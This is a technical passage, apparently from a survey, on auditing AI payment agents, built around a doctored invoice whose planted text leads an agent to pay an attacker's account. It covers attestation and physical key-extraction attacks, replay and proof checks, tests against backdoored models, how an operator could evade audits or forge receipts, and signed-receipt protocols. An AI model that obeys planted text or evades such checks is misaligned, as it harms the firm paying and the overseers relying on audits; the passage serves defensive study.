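The doctored invoice shows how this works, with made-up numbers. Suppose the supplier has number 17 on the approved list and two accounts on file, 41 and 58, while the attacker's account is 73. The amount is within the limit, so the range check gives 0. The two rules then come out as follows:

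```
Rule A:  (17 − 17)² + 0                         = 0
Rule B:  (17 − 17)² + 0 + (73 − 41)² × (73 − 58)²
         = 0 + 0 + 1,024 × 225                  = 230,400
```

Under Rule A, the agent's side can produce a valid certificate for the payment to the attacker. Under Rule B it can't, because the result isn't 0. If the order named account 58, the last factor, and so the whole expression, would be 0. The cryptography works equally well for both rules, and only the choice of rule determines whether the bank pays the attacker. More generally, Gabbay points out that a certificate doesn't show that the policy was the right one, or that the compiler translated it correctly.

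The certificate contains an identifier for the policy, the proposed action, public data about it, references to the approved verification key and settings, and the proof itself. In the invoice case, the list of accounts would have to be part of the public data, at least as a hash that the firm has signed. If the operator could supply the list privately, the operator could add account 73 to it and obtain a valid certificate under Rule B. The certificate has no separate field for the agent's identity or a one-time number, so these would also have to go into the public data to prevent someone from reusing a certificate.

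This proposal is at an earlier stage than the other one. Gabbay gives the mathematics and examples, such as computing powers of a number, which show that the method can handle step-by-step calculations. The paper contains no working agent system or timings, and describes the conversion into practical cryptographic schemes as ongoing work. For simple rules like A and B, the bank could evaluate the formula itself much faster than it could verify a proof. Certificates would be more useful where the check needs confidential data or a long calculation that the bank doesn't want to repeat.

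### Broad mandates or constant approval

The firm could avoid open mandates and have an employee approve every payment. At 30 seconds each, 1,000 invoices a month would take more than eight hours. The greater problem is that nearly all the invoices are genuine, so an employee who has approved hundreds in a row is likely to stop reading them closely. This is consent exhaustion, where so many requests arrive that approval becomes a reflex. The firm would then have a valid signature on every payment, but the signatures would be poor evidence that anyone had thought about the payments.

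A very broad mandate avoids the interruptions, but it lets a manipulated agent do more harm. A long-lived mandate, like a long-lived token, adds to the risk because repeated payments under the ceiling could add up to a large loss. AP2 recommends the shortest expiry that lets the agent finish its task, whereas the second layer of Verifiable Intent can last up to 30 days. A month-long mandate therefore also needs an overall budget, and the bank has to track spending against it.

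Rule B is a middle course because it separates routine payments from unusual ones. Suppose 20 of the 1,000 invoices name an account that isn't on file. The bank can process the rest under the mandate and send those 20 to an employee. If the employee spent ten minutes on each, long enough to call the supplier, the checks would take three hours and twenty minutes a month, less than half the time needed to glance at all 1,000.

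A forged invoice can also mislead the employee, so the approval screen should include information the attacker can't supply. For example, the bank could use its own records to show that the firm has paid this supplier before, but never into this account.

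## Proof of which model produced the action

Suppose the operator in the invoice case promised the firm a particular model, then switched to a cheaper one. The cheaper model returns its tool call in the same format, the agent software turns the call into a payment order, and the signing proxy signs it. The bank's check succeeds because the signature covers the order but not the calculation behind it. It would also succeed if one of the operator's employees had typed in the account number. Zhou (2026) points out in *Governing Dynamic Capabilities*, the preprint that describes the A2Auth certificates, that an agent with a valid certificate can run any model internally and sign the output.

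The switch could affect who is to blame, because some models obey planted text more often than others. In Dziemian and colleagues' competition, the highest rate of obeying such text was 17 times the lowest. The model company could also cause the switch, for example by serving a 4-bit copy to save memory, or by mistake. In *DiFR*, Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) mention a bug at Anthropic that stopped the software from choosing the most likely tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes). The bug went undetected for weeks, although some answers to English prompts contained Thai or Chinese characters.

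An outsider can look for evidence in three places: the hardware, a rerun of the model, or a mathematical proof.

### Remote attestation

In remote attestation, the evidence is a signature by a key inside the processor, which the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to extract. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, describe the arrangement for Intel processors with NVIDIA GPUs. If the model company used it, a check would go roughly like this:

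1. The company starts its model server in a protected virtual machine. The hardware encrypts the machine's memory with keys that the host's operating system never has.
2. The processor hashes the software as it loads. The result is the measurement m.
3. The software creates a key pair for signing its outputs, with public key pk_vm.
4. The auditor sends a random number r, so that nobody can answer with an old statement.
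5. The processor signs a statement, called a quote, with its own key sk_cpu:

```
quote = Sign(sk_cpu, m || r || H(pk_vm))
```

6. The GPU signs a separate report on its own state. The model does nearly all its calculations there, so a quote from the main processor alone would leave most of the work unprotected.
7. The auditor checks both statements and decides:

```
accept  ⇔  Intel certified the processor's key
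        ∧  NVIDIA certified the GPU's key
        ∧  r is the number just sent
        ∧  the firmware has no known flaws
        ∧  the GPU's protected mode is on
        ∧  m = m_expected
```

If the auditor accepts and the measured software keeps its signing key secret, an output with a valid signature under pk_vm came from that software.

The last condition requires the auditor to know the correct value of m. The company can publish the server's source code so that others can build it and compute m. The measurement covers the software present at launch, but a server usually reads the model's weights from disk afterwards. The measured program must therefore hash the weights and run the model only if the hash is correct. If the weights are secret, the auditor learns only that the server used a file with a certain hash, and needs the company's signature to connect that hash with the model's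 name.

A quote also describes one machine at one time. To use a quote as evidence about the payment to the attacker, someone would have had to request and save it before the dispute began. The operator's server needs separate attestation, because a quote from the model company doesn't show what the agent software did with the answer.

### What protected hardware costs

The slowdown from protection now depends more on the software than on the chips. Asad and Grunseid, of the company Confidential.ai, compared protected and unprotected runs on the same machine with NVIDIA's B200 GPUs. Most of the slowdown came from communication, because each instruction to the GPU travelled over an encrypted channel and took about 12 microseconds longer. In a synthetic test that sent 181 instructions per step, protection made each step take 2.41 times as long, but only 1.04 times as long when the software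 bundled the instructions.

On the older H100 GPU, Chrapek, Copik and Mettaz (2025), in *Confidential LLM Inference*, measured smaller losses than Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*. The latter report throughput gaps of 17.7% and 21.1% for their two models, but they divide by the speed of the protected run. Measured against the normal run, as in this table, the losses are smaller:

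| Test | GPU | Throughput lost |
|---|---|---|
| Asad and Grunseid, tuned software | B200 | about 1% to 3% |
| Asad and Grunseid, standard software | B200 | 30% to 40% |
| Chrapek and colleagues | H100 | 4% to 8% |
| Wang and colleagues | H100 | 15.0% and 17.5% |

Any of these slowdowns would probably be tolerable for a payment agent, but the figures measure only speed. Asad and Grunseid assumed the hardware was secure, and Wang and colleagues had Secure Boot, which checks the startup software, turned off.

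### Physical attacks on the hardware

Protected hardware is meant to compute correctly on machines that users don't control, according to *TEE.fail*, a Georgia Tech page about an attack of the same name. In autumn 2025, researchers published three attacks that undermine this: Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail. In each, an attacker with physical access puts a small device between the processor and its memory. The first two worked on servers with older DDR4 memory, and TEE.fail extended the method to DDR5.

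TEE.fail exploits the deterministic memory encryption that Intel and AMD use, in which identical data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext. The researchers could work out secret keys by watching the memory traffic. The Hacker News (2025) reports that their equipment cost under $1,000 and that they extracted attestation keys even from fully updated machines in trusted status. Earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000.

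An attacker who has sk_cpu can sign a quote for software that never ran:

```
forged quote = Sign(sk_cpu, m_expected || r || H(pk_attacker))
```

This quote passes the auditor's checks on the processor, and the attacker can then sign any output with their own key. SecurityWeek reports that the stolen keys also compromise NVIDIA's GPU protection, which lets an attacker run AI workloads with no protection.

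According to SC Media, neither Intel nor AMD plans to issue mitigations. Both companies consider physical attacks outside the scope of these products. That position is reasonable if the concern is a hacker on the internet or another customer of the same cloud. It is less reassuring when the auditor distrusts the company that owns the servers, because that company has physical access to them.

Attestation is therefore much stronger evidence when the suspect has no physical access to the machine. If the operator rents a server from a large cloud provider, the operator's staff can't attach a device to the server's memory. The auditor then has to trust the cloud provider's guards and employees, but they have no obvious interest in the 1,940 euros. The auditor also needs evidence that the quote came from a machine in that data centre, because a key stolen from a machine elsewhere could sign an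 equally convincing quote.

### Running the model again

Replay needs no special hardware. An auditor runs the claimed model on the recorded input and compares the result with the recorded output. (The input needs a signature from whoever supplied it, a subject for the next section, or the operator could present one that fits the output.)

Even when a provider is honest, rerunning the model can give a different answer. Computers round numbers, so the order of addition can change the result. With four significant digits, 1,000 + 0.4 + 0.4 comes to 1,000 if added from left to right, because each 0.4 is lost in rounding. Adding the two small numbers first gives 1,001. Inside a GPU, the order depends partly on how many other requests it is processing. A tiny difference can change the choice between two almost equally likely tokens, and all the text that follows may then change too. Karvonen and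 colleagues cite a test in which a model answered the same prompt 1,000 times, always choosing its most likely token, and produced 80 different answers. Software that fixes the order of the calculations can remove this variation on identical hardware, but providers use many kinds of GPU and software.

Models also usually choose tokens partly at random, and a setting called the temperature, T, controls how much. At T = 0, the software always takes the token with the highest score. DiFR, the method that Karvonen and colleagues propose, deals with the randomness by having the provider and the auditor share a seed, the number from which the software generates its random values. For each possible token i, the software computes

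```
z_i = score_i + T × noise_i
```

and chooses the token with the highest z. The auditor doesn't generate a new answer. Instead, the auditor feeds the model the recorded input and output together, adds the same noise, and measures how far each recorded token t fell short of the best one:

```
δ = max(z) − z_t
```

If the recorded token is the one the auditor would have chosen, δ is 0. The auditor averages δ over many tokens and compares the result with honest runs of the same model.

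In DiFR's tests, over 98% of tokens matched. The auditor starts each step from the provider's own text, so one mismatch doesn't affect later tokens. Zhou describes the 98% figure as the result of regenerating the output, which is a harder test. If each token in a regenerated output had an independent 98% chance of matching, a 50-token answer would be identical 36% of the time, and a 200-token answer less than 2% of the time.

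DiFR distinguished a 4-bit copy from the full model almost perfectly with 300 tokens of output. It typically needed 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect that the model's working memory was stored at lower precision. A single payment order is much shorter, so the method is better at showing that a provider generally runs the right model than at showing that one order came from it. A hand-typed account number should be easier to detect, because the model would normally have given those digits very low scores.

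A variant of DiFR compares compressed records of the model's internal values and can detect a 4-bit copy of the model from two tokens. But a dishonest provider could write any text, run the right model over it and record the internal values, and the check would succeed even though the model didn't generate the text.

DiFR requires the model's weights, so outsiders can use it only on open models. For the closed model in the invoice case, the model company would have to run the check itself or give an independent auditor access to the weights. Providers must also let customers set the seed, except at temperature 0, where the seed makes no difference.

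Karvonen and colleagues used this exception to examine five public services that offered Llama 3.1 8B in November 2025, sending each one 2,000 prompts. Groq's outputs were close to the full-precision reference, and Silicon Flow's matched the reduced precision it advertised. Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra differed more, but Cerebras and DeepInfra used an older template for assembling prompts, which probably explains much of the difference. A mismatch therefore doesn't prove that a provider ran a worse model. A match at T = 0 doesn't rule out cheating either, since a provider could run the correct model for those requests and a cheaper one for the rest.

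Replay takes a modest amount of computing power. According to Karvonen and colleagues, hardware often processes a finished text three to five times as fast as it generates one, and an auditor can check a small sample. Zhou argues that checking an arbitrary computation takes at least as much computing power as doing it, so full checking leaves at most half of the available computing power for useful work. This seems too pessimistic for language models.

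### Comparing answers without the weights

Zhou tried a simpler comparison that anyone with access to a model's API can make. Zhou sent 100 prompts to nine models from seven providers at temperature zero and repeated each prompt ten times. The main measure, CharMatch, is the share of positions at which two texts have the same character. An extra word near the start of one text shifts everything after it, so two answers with the same meaning can score close to 0.

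Repeated answers from the same model had an average CharMatch of 0.538, and answers from different models averaged 0.114. The averages for repeated answers ranged from 0.987 for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.169 for Kimi K2.5. Zhou treats this consistency as a property of the models, but the requests went through OpenRouter, a service that forwards them to model hosts. If it sent repeats to different hosts, some of the variation would come from the hosts. The number of requests is also unclear, since sending 100 prompts to nine models ten times each would take 9,000 requests, but the paper reports 5,400.

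An auditor needs a threshold to use CharMatch as a test. Zhou proposes 0.10 for prose, but the average score between providers is 0.114, so an average answer from the wrong model would pass. Zhou describes this average as "well below" 0.10, which would be true of a different threshold in the paper, 0.146, the one that separated the models best. The average covers all types of task, and prose alone may score lower, but the paper doesn't give that figure.

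Even at the better threshold, 0.146, the share of wrong models that pass and the share of honest reruns that fail add up to about 43%. Zhou estimates elsewhere that about 2% of answers from a substituted model would pass. If that holds here, around 41% of honest reruns would fail.

CharMatch also gives the same weight to every character. Suppose a tool call has 300 characters, 22 of which are the account number. If someone replaces the whole number, at least 278 characters still match, which gives a score of 0.93. That score would pass even the threshold of 0.85 that Zhou used to catch a forged output in a test with several agents. For payments, an auditor should compare the payee, amount and account number exactly.

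### What 50 successful checks prove

Zhou also derives a limit on how different a substituted model can be if it passes every check. Let p be the share of real prompts on which its answer would fail. The probability that it passes n independent checks is (1 − p)^n. If this probability is below a small number a, such as 1%, the auditor rules out that value of p. The values that remain satisfy

```
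(1 − p)^n ≥ a
1 − p     ≥ a^(1/n)
p         ≤ 1 − a^(1/n) = e
```

For n = 50 and a = 0.01:

```
e = 1 − 0.01^(1/50) = 1 − 0.912 = 0.088
```

After 50 successful checks, the auditor can say with 99% confidence that the model would fail on at most 8.8% of prompts. For a firm with 1,000 invoices a month, that still allows 88 bad answers. More checks lower the limit slowly:

| Successful checks | Largest share of failing prompts, at 99% confidence |
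|---|---|
| 10 | 36.9% |
| 50 | 8.8% |
| 200 | 2.3% |
| 500 | 0.9% |
| 4,603 | 0.1% |

The derivation is correct, but it assumes that the audit prompts are a random sample of real use. If the auditor tests the model on programming questions, 50 successes are little evidence of which model handles invoices, because the operator could run the promised model for programming and the cheap one for everything else.

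The operator must also be unable to recognise an audit. Audit prompts might all arrive on the first of the month, come from the same account or use temperature zero. An operator who notices the pattern can use the promised model for those requests only and pass every audit, even if p is 100% for real invoices.

In a better procedure, the operator first commits to a record of all inputs and outputs, for example by giving the auditor a hash of it. The auditor then picks entries at random and replays them. The operator can't tell in advance which requests will be replayed, so it can't handle only those honestly, though it could still leave some requests out of the record.

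The bound also assumes that the model passes every check, which is difficult even for an honest operator. If honest reruns fail 1% of the time, the operator has only a 61% chance of passing all 50. Allowing one failure would improve those odds, but it would raise the bound from 8.8% to 12.6%.

Zhou tested replay against models with hidden backdoors, which behave differently when a prompt contains a trigger. The checks detected at least 90% of the substitutions in every configuration. These backdoors were easy to detect because the training that installed them also changed the models' ordinary answers. Zhou leaves open whether replay could detect a more careful substitution. If a substitution affects only one invoice in 1,000, a random sample of 50 has only a 5% chance of including that invoice, so an auditor investigating a suspicious payment should replay the input that led to it.

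### Zero-knowledge proofs of inference

A zero-knowledge proof can show that a model produced an output without revealing the weights or requiring the auditor to run the model. The earlier proofs of authorisation showed that an action meets a rule, whereas a proof of inference covers the model's calculation. The prover first publishes a commitment to the weights, a short value that fixes them without revealing them. In its basic form, the proof then shows:

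```
public:    commitment c, input x, output y
private:   weights W

The prover knows a W such that
  Commit(W)   = c     these are the committed weights
  Model(W, x) = y     the model with these weights turns x into y
```

The difficulty is the size of the calculation, because the prover has to express each step of the model as arithmetic that the proof system can check. *NanoZK* (2026) produces a separate proof for each layer and hashes the values that pass from one layer to the next. The verifier checks all the proofs and compares the commitment to the weights with the announced model. The prover can work on the layers in parallel, and each proof is only about 7 kilobytes.

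*zkLLMPoT* (October 2026) has the newest proving times. The system proves how someone trained a model, but it also includes proofs of the model's calculations on a 512-token text. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured an older system, zkLLM, for comparison. *Binding Agent ID* (2025) instead uses a virtual machine that can prove the execution of ordinary programs. Zhou gives its proving time as about 120 seconds per interaction for a model with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up the weights).

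| System | Model size in parameters | Time to produce a proof | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLMPoT | 0.125 billion | 15.7 seconds | *zkLLMPoT* |
| zkLLMPoT | Four models between 1 and 2 billion | 41 to 59 seconds | *zkLLMPoT* |
| zkLLMPoT | 13 billion | 130.6 seconds | *zkLLMPoT* |
| zkLLM | 7 billion | 388.3 seconds | *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* |
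| zkLLM | 13 billion | 803 seconds, plus 986 for the commitment | Karvonen and colleagues |
| Binding Agent ID | 7 billion | About 120 seconds | Zhou |

The systems don't all prove the same thing, so the table is only a rough comparison. It does suggest that proofs for models of this size now take minutes, rather than the weeks estimated earlier. Karvonen and colleagues cite a calculation that zkLLM would need 18 days to prove a 2,000-token answer, but it assumes a separate proof for each token. A model can process a finished text in a single pass, as in DiFR, so one proof could in principle cover all its tokens.

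Agents are still a hard case because they read long texts and may call their models dozens of times for one task. In zkLLMPoT, the slowest step to prove is softmax, in which the model weighs every token against the others. Softmax accounts for 56% to 64% of the proving time for the models between 1 and 2 billion parameters, and the time it takes grows roughly with the square of the text's length. By a simple extrapolation from 512 tokens to 8,192, this step alone would take around two hours. Even at 120 seconds each, 30 calls would need an hour of proving, although the prover could do this work after the payment or on several machines at once.

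Some proofs take less computation but show less. The protocol in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* commits to all the intermediate values in 5.8 milliseconds, then reveals the values along a path through the network. The auditor checks that path in about 12 milliseconds instead of checking the whole calculation. The proof is about 3.4 megabytes, compared with 183 kilobytes for zkLLM.

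Zhou's proof shows that two texts have a CharMatch above the threshold without revealing either text, and it takes 174 milliseconds for an output of about 1,000 characters. It doesn't show that the declared model wrote the second text, so the auditor has to trust whoever did the replay.

A full proof also depends on the auditor knowing which model's weights the commitment covers. If the operator commits to the cheap model's weights and calls them by the expensive model's name, the proof will still be valid. The model company therefore has to sign the commitment, as it would sign the hash of a weights file.

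### One unverifiable agent in a chain

Suppose the operator splits the invoice work between two agents. The first extracts the supplier, amount and account number from the invoice, and the second turns these values into a payment order. The auditor can replay the second agent but cannot check the first. A successful replay shows that the second agent correctly processed the account number it received, but not whether that number came from the first agent's declared model, another model or an employee.

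Zhou generalises this to a chain that starts with a human principal, v0:

```
v0 → v1 → ... → vk → ... → vn
```

If vk is the first agent that nobody can verify, its output may come from any model. The next agent takes that output as its input, so checking it shows only that it calculated correctly from an input of uncertain origin. The same is true of each agent after it. Zhou concludes that checks on the later agents can't establish a chain of verified calculations from the principal to the final output.

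To limit the problem, Zhou recommends putting models with highly repeatable answers in the middle of a chain and less repeatable ones at the end. Where that isn't possible, a person, protected hardware or a second run of the model can check the output before it goes to the next agent.

The theorem assumes that everything an agent reads has passed down the chain from the principal. The doctored invoice came from outside the chain, so the later agents would have been working with the attacker's account number even if the auditor had verified every agent in it.

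### The right model and the doctored invoice

Suppose an agent processes a doctored invoice and pays the attacker's account. The operator used the promised model on attested hardware, the auditor's replay matches, and a zero-knowledge proof confirms the calculation. All three checks correctly pass, because the model did produce that payment from that invoice.

That would clear the operator of switching the model. But if the model's behaviour is random, even a perfect replay may reveal little about how likely the mistake was. If a model obeys planted text in 0.5% of attempts, an auditor who has the seed can reproduce one such failure exactly, but would have to run the same invoice many times with different seeds to estimate how often it happens.

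The checks also don't cover what happens after the model produces its output. The agent software could receive a tool call with the real supplier's account number and send the bank an order with a different one. To rule that out, the auditor has to compare the verified tool call with the order the bank received.

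## Signed receipts for individual actions

The auditor can compare the model's tool call with the payment order only if someone kept a reliable copy of the order. The operator and the bank each have a copy in their logs, but either could have edited its own after the dispute began. If one of them signs a receipt at the time of the payment and someone else keeps a copy, the signer can't later change the account number without contradicting that copy.

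### What a receipt has to contain

Errico (2026), in *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)*, sets minimum requirements for software that intercepts an agent's actions before they take effect. AARM is one researcher's proposal. It requires a signed receipt for every action, including those the software blocks. For the doctored invoice, a receipt might look like this:

| Part | Required contents | In the invoice case |
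|---|---|---|
| Action | Tool, operation, parameters, time | Bank API, payment, 1,940 euros to account 73, 09:12 |
| Context | Session identifier, context gathered so far | Copy 17's session, in which it has opened an invoice |
| Identity | Human principal, service account, agent instance, role and privileges | The firm's accounts manager, the operator's account at the bank, copy 17, payments up to 2,000 euros |
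| Decision | Result, matching policy, reason | Allowed under the rule for approved suppliers |
| Approval or deferral | Who approved the action, or why it had to wait, and when this was settled | None |
| Outcome | Result or error | The bank accepted the order |
| Signature | A signature over all of this that anyone can check offline | Made with the operator's key |

The decision can take five values: allow, deny, modify, wait for a person's approval, or wait for more information. An action that waits for information gets a second receipt when the software decides or the time runs out. If the decision is "modify", the software changes the parameters before passing the request on. The required fields cover the parameters only once, so a developer who wants the receipt to match both the model's tool call and the bank's copy has to record both versions.

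The context would help most in the invoice case. Errico's formal model adds the output of every tool call to the context, which would put the doctored invoice's text in the receipt. The minimum requirements cover only earlier actions, the sensitivity of the data and, where available, the user's original request. A receipt that complies with AARM could therefore show that the agent opened an invoice but not what the invoice contained.

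### One description for each action

Suppose the bank's API accepts both of these orders:

```
Order 1:  {"account": "73", "amount": 1940.00, "currency": "EUR"}
Order 2:  {"currency": "EUR", "amount_cents": 194000, "account": "73"}
```

Both pay the same sum into the same account, but their hashes differ. If an employee approves the first and the agent sends the second, a check that compares hashes will find no approval. An auditor comparing the operator's receipt for one with the bank's receipt for the other will think they describe different payments. Sorting the fields alphabetically doesn't solve this, because the software must also treat 194,000 cents and 1,940 euros as the same amount.

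CAVA, the design by Wang that ties approvals to exact descriptions of actions, therefore translates each request into a canonical action before anyone approves or signs it. In simplified form:

```
C = (schema version, runtime, program, operation, risk category,
     systems touched, reversibility, target, metadata)
F = H(selected fields of C, in a fixed order)
```

The approval and the receipt both contain the fingerprint F instead of the original text. Wang's main example is publishing code with Git, which an agent can do in several ways:

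```
Plain command:        git push origin main
Inside a new shell:   bash -c "git push origin main"
After a variable:     env NAME=value git push origin main
With a Git setting:   git -c push.default=simple push origin main
```

All four commands upload the branch "main" to the repository called "origin", so they should have the same fingerprint. A rule that matches only the exact text of the plain command would miss the other three.

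It is hard to decide which differences to ignore. The third command uses `env` to set variables, and Git reads some of them, including GIT_DIR, which can make it upload a different project. A translator that always discards the `env` part would therefore give uploads of two different projects the same fingerprint. Payments raise a similar problem, because Wang's reference list has a field for the target, such as an account, but none for the amount. If the amount goes into the metadata and F leaves the metadata out, approval of a 1,940-euro payment would also cover one of 194,000 euros.

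In Wang's own benchmark, CAVA scored a perfect 1.0 on all nine measures. The test is small, with 12 rewritten commands for recognising equivalent actions and 8 pairs for telling different ones apart. The comparison methods looked only at a command's exact text or first words, so they were unlikely to match rewritten commands. Wang presents the results as regression evidence for this collection, not as a claim about all systems. CAVA also can't translate some requests. For example, a script called `release-prod.sh` could do anything, so CAVA is supposed to report lower coverage for it or send it to a person for review.

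A bank API is an easier case than a command line because the bank's software has to work out the payee, amount and currency before it can pay. The bank could publish that interpretation as the canonical form and have both sides sign it.

### Who could sign

Three parties are in a position to sign a receipt for the payment. They have different information and different opportunities to cheat.

| Signer | Information it has | Information it lacks | What it could falsify |
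|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's own runtime | The instructions, the context, and each call that passes through its code | Calls that bypass its code; what the service did internally | Any part of the receipt, if the operator or an intruder controls the machine |
| A gateway run by the operator | Each request routed through it, and the reply | The context, unless the runtime sends it; requests that take another route | Any part of the receipt, if the operator wants to |
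| The service | The request it received and what it did in response | What the agent had read; requests that never arrived; calls to other services | Its own account of the request and the result |

A misbehaving agent can bypass the gateway less easily than the runtime, because the operator can configure the network to send all tool traffic through the gateway. Errico lists what the gateway would still miss, including direct database connections, local files and shell commands. A monitor in the operating system's kernel is harder to evade, but it records low-level events such as opening a connection. It can't distinguish a payment from a balance query in encrypted traffic, though it could reveal a connection to the bank that has no receipt.

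Companies that use a hosted agent, such as ChatGPT, control neither the runtime nor the network. Errico proposes that the vendor call the customer's own policy service before every action. The customer could then sign the receipts, but it would be signing whatever the vendor reported.

Errico assumes that the AARM software and its keys are trustworthy, and acknowledges that every guarantee would be undermined if the software were compromised. That assumption makes sense for a firm that wants protection from its own agent. In the invoice case, though, the operator runs both the runtime and the gateway, and the auditor has to establish, among other things, whether the operator is honest.

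### Signing on the agent's side

Gupta (2025), in *Verifiability-First Agents*, puts a wrapper around the agent's tool calls. For each call, the wrapper hashes the arguments, forwards the request and hashes the result. A separate local service, which holds the signing key, then signs the receipt:

```
R = (id, tool, H(arguments), H(result), time, signature)
```

The service rejects calls that bypass the wrapper. Smaller models and fixed rules check the receipts against a written specification of what the agent may do. If something looks wrong, the system asks the agent to explain its choice and signs the explanation. That signature protects the wording of the explanation, but the model may still have made it up.

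Reading the invoice is also a tool call, so one receipt would contain the hash of the doctored invoice and a later one the hash of the payment order. Anyone with the saved files could match them to the receipts and reconstruct the order of events. The model has no access to the key, so planted text can't make it forge a receipt directly. But the operator fully controls the machine and could have the local service sign a receipt for an invoice that never existed.

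Gupta compared this system with conventional log monitoring, but the paper's figures conflict. According to the text, the system found violations 12.4% faster. In the results table, it took 11.9 seconds against 21.8 for log monitoring, which is 45% faster. The false-alarm rate is under 7% in the text and 9% in the table. The tests are therefore weak evidence of how well the approach works.

### Credentials that AgentField issues for actions

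AgentField, a platform for building and running agents, already issues verifiable credentials for what agents do. According to its *Verifiable credentials*, each run of an agent's function can produce a credential with identifiers for the run and the workflow, decentralized identifiers for the caller and the function, hashes of the input and output, the status, the duration and a signature. The credential has no fields for the policy or the approval, both of which AARM requires.

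A single run of a function can also include several actions or none. If the function in the invoice case took the invoice as input and returned only "paid", the credential would contain the invoice's hash but no record of the account number.

AgentField's *Identity & Trust* says auditors can verify an exported file, and describes the process this way: "No trust required. Pure cryptography." AgentField's *Cryptographic receipts for every AI decision* says "Logs can lie; signatures cannot." Whether these claims hold depends on who can use the signing keys.

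The platform's central server, called the control plane, derives the keys from a master seed and keeps them in an encrypted store, according to AgentField's *Decentralized Identity*. Anyone with the seed can recompute every agent's key. According to the software's reference page on pkg.go.dev, registration returns the generated keys to the agent, which later asks the control plane to generate each credential. AgentField's pages are inconsistent about where the signing happens, since one says that the agent's software signs with the function's key before submitting the result. Either way, a company that runs its own control plane can presumably sign as any of its agents.

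Suppose the operator in the invoice case does this, and that one of its employees actually typed in the attacker's account number. A month later, the operator could write a doctored invoice, hash it, fill in the date of the payment and sign the credential with the agent's key. The auditor's offline check would confirm that the signature was valid and the document unaltered since signing. It would not detect that the operator had signed it a month late. (The offline check also can't tell whether someone has revoked the credential.)

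*Identity & Trust* also claims that agents can't deny their actions. But the auditor is worried that the operator, who can use the agent's key, will invent evidence, not that the agent will deny the payment. The credentials would be much better evidence if the platform sent each one to the firm or a transparency log immediately, because the operator would then have had to prepare any forgery before anyone complained.

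### Sello: receipts from the service

*Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) describes Sello, a protocol in which the service that receives the call holds the signing key. Sello assumes that an attacker may control both the agent and the operator's systems, but has neither the service's signing key nor the principal's decryption key. Sello is at version 0.1, and Figuera calls its security analysis informal.

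With Sello, the payment in the invoice case would go like this:

1. The firm creates a key pair for encryption. The issuer of the agent's access token puts the firm's public key, pk_firm, into the token and signs it.
2. The agent sends the payment order with the token. The bank checks the token's signature and takes pk_firm from it.
3. The bank executes the order or refuses it.
4. The bank writes the receipt, encrypts the body so that only the firm can read it, and signs the result:

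```
body     = agent, action type, H(order), H(reply), result, time
header   = name of the bank's key, H(token), log address, version
c        = Encrypt(pk_firm, body), tied to header
receipt  = header, c, Sign(sk_bank, header || c)
```

5. The bank submits the receipt to a transparency log listed in the token, and the log returns an inclusion proof.

The firm can look for receipts at any time without asking the operator. It hashes the token and searches the log for entries with that hash. For each one, it checks the log address and the inclusion proof, looks up the bank's public key in a registry, verifies the signature and decrypts the body. Outside witnesses also sign the log's root, which makes it harder to show different people different versions of the log.

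The bank needs to know whose key to encrypt receipts to, and it can't ask the agent, because a dishonest operator would supply its own. The key is therefore in a signed token, and changing it invalidates the signature. This works only if the issuer has the right key. If the operator could order tokens from the bank with any encryption key it liked, the receipts would go to the operator and the firm couldn't read them.

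Tying the bank's encrypted text to the header stops a dishonest service from copying it from the public log and passing it off as its own by signing it. The copy would need a header naming the dishonest service's key, and the firm's decryption would then fail.

**Finding the receipts.** The firm needs the exact token or its hash to search the log. Short-lived tokens limit the damage from theft, but they give the firm more tokens to track. If the operator runs 40 copies of the agent around the clock, the firm has to track 960 tokens a day if each lasts an hour, and 11,520 if each lasts five minutes. The issuer could send the hashes to the firm automatically. If the firm relied on the operator for them, the operator could hide a token along with all its receipts. Even with every hash, the firm can't be sure that the log returned every matching receipt. The next section covers this problem.

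In version 0.1, the registry is a file that maps each key's name to a service and a public key. Whoever signs the file could add a false key for the bank, and Figuera calls the registry a stopgap.

### Revocation by the log's clock

If someone steals the bank's signing key, they can forge receipts and date them before the theft. Sello therefore ignores the date in the receipt when it applies a revocation, and uses the time at which the log added the entry:

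```
reject  ⇔  the key is on the revocation list
        ∧  log time ≥ revocation time
```

Suppose a thief copies the key on 3 May and the bank revokes it from 10 May. On 12 May, the thief signs a false receipt dated 1 May. The log adds it that day, after the revocation, so the firm rejects it. Genuine receipts that the log added in April stay valid.

A forgery logged on 5 May would still pass. The bank could move the revocation time back to 3 May, but the firm would then also reject the genuine receipts from that week. A receipt would also fail if the bank signed it just before the revocation and the log added it just after. The firm may keep using its copy of the registry for up to 24 hours, so it could accept a revoked key for most of a day.

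Figuera knows of no earlier use of log time for revocation, but Sigstore already uses its log's timestamp in a similar way to deal with expired certificates. Both methods require trusting the log's timestamps.

### What the receipts cost

Figuera measured the cryptographic work on a laptop with an Apple M2 processor, using a mock log in the same process. A complete signed receipt is 467 bytes, whatever the size of the action, because the body contains only hashes of the request and reply. In the longest runs, of 1,000 receipts each, the median time was 0.45 milliseconds to create a receipt and 0.28 milliseconds to verify one. The slowest 1% took more than about 1.5 milliseconds to create and 1.0 milliseconds to verify.

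A bank could easily handle this. Even at 1,000 calls per second, receipts would use less than half of one processor core. Storage would be a bigger burden at that rate, since the receipts would add about 40 gigabytes a day to the log.

The measurements leave out the time needed to send a receipt over the network and have a real log add it. Figuera suggests that the service reply to the agent first and submit the receipt in the background. But if the bank's server crashed before submitting the receipt, the payment could go through without one. Proofs from a real log would also be longer than the mock log's 253-byte proofs. For a log with a million entries, the hashes in each proof alone would take up about 640 bytes.

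### Collusion, replay and lost keys

Sello protects the firm from the operator, but a service can still sign a false receipt. If the service and the operator collude, the firm cannot tell from a single receipt that it is false. Figuera responds that many real tasks involve several services, so a faked task would lack receipts from the honest services. This works for a trip with a flight, a hotel and a hired car, but less well for a single payment order, which the agent sends only to the bank.

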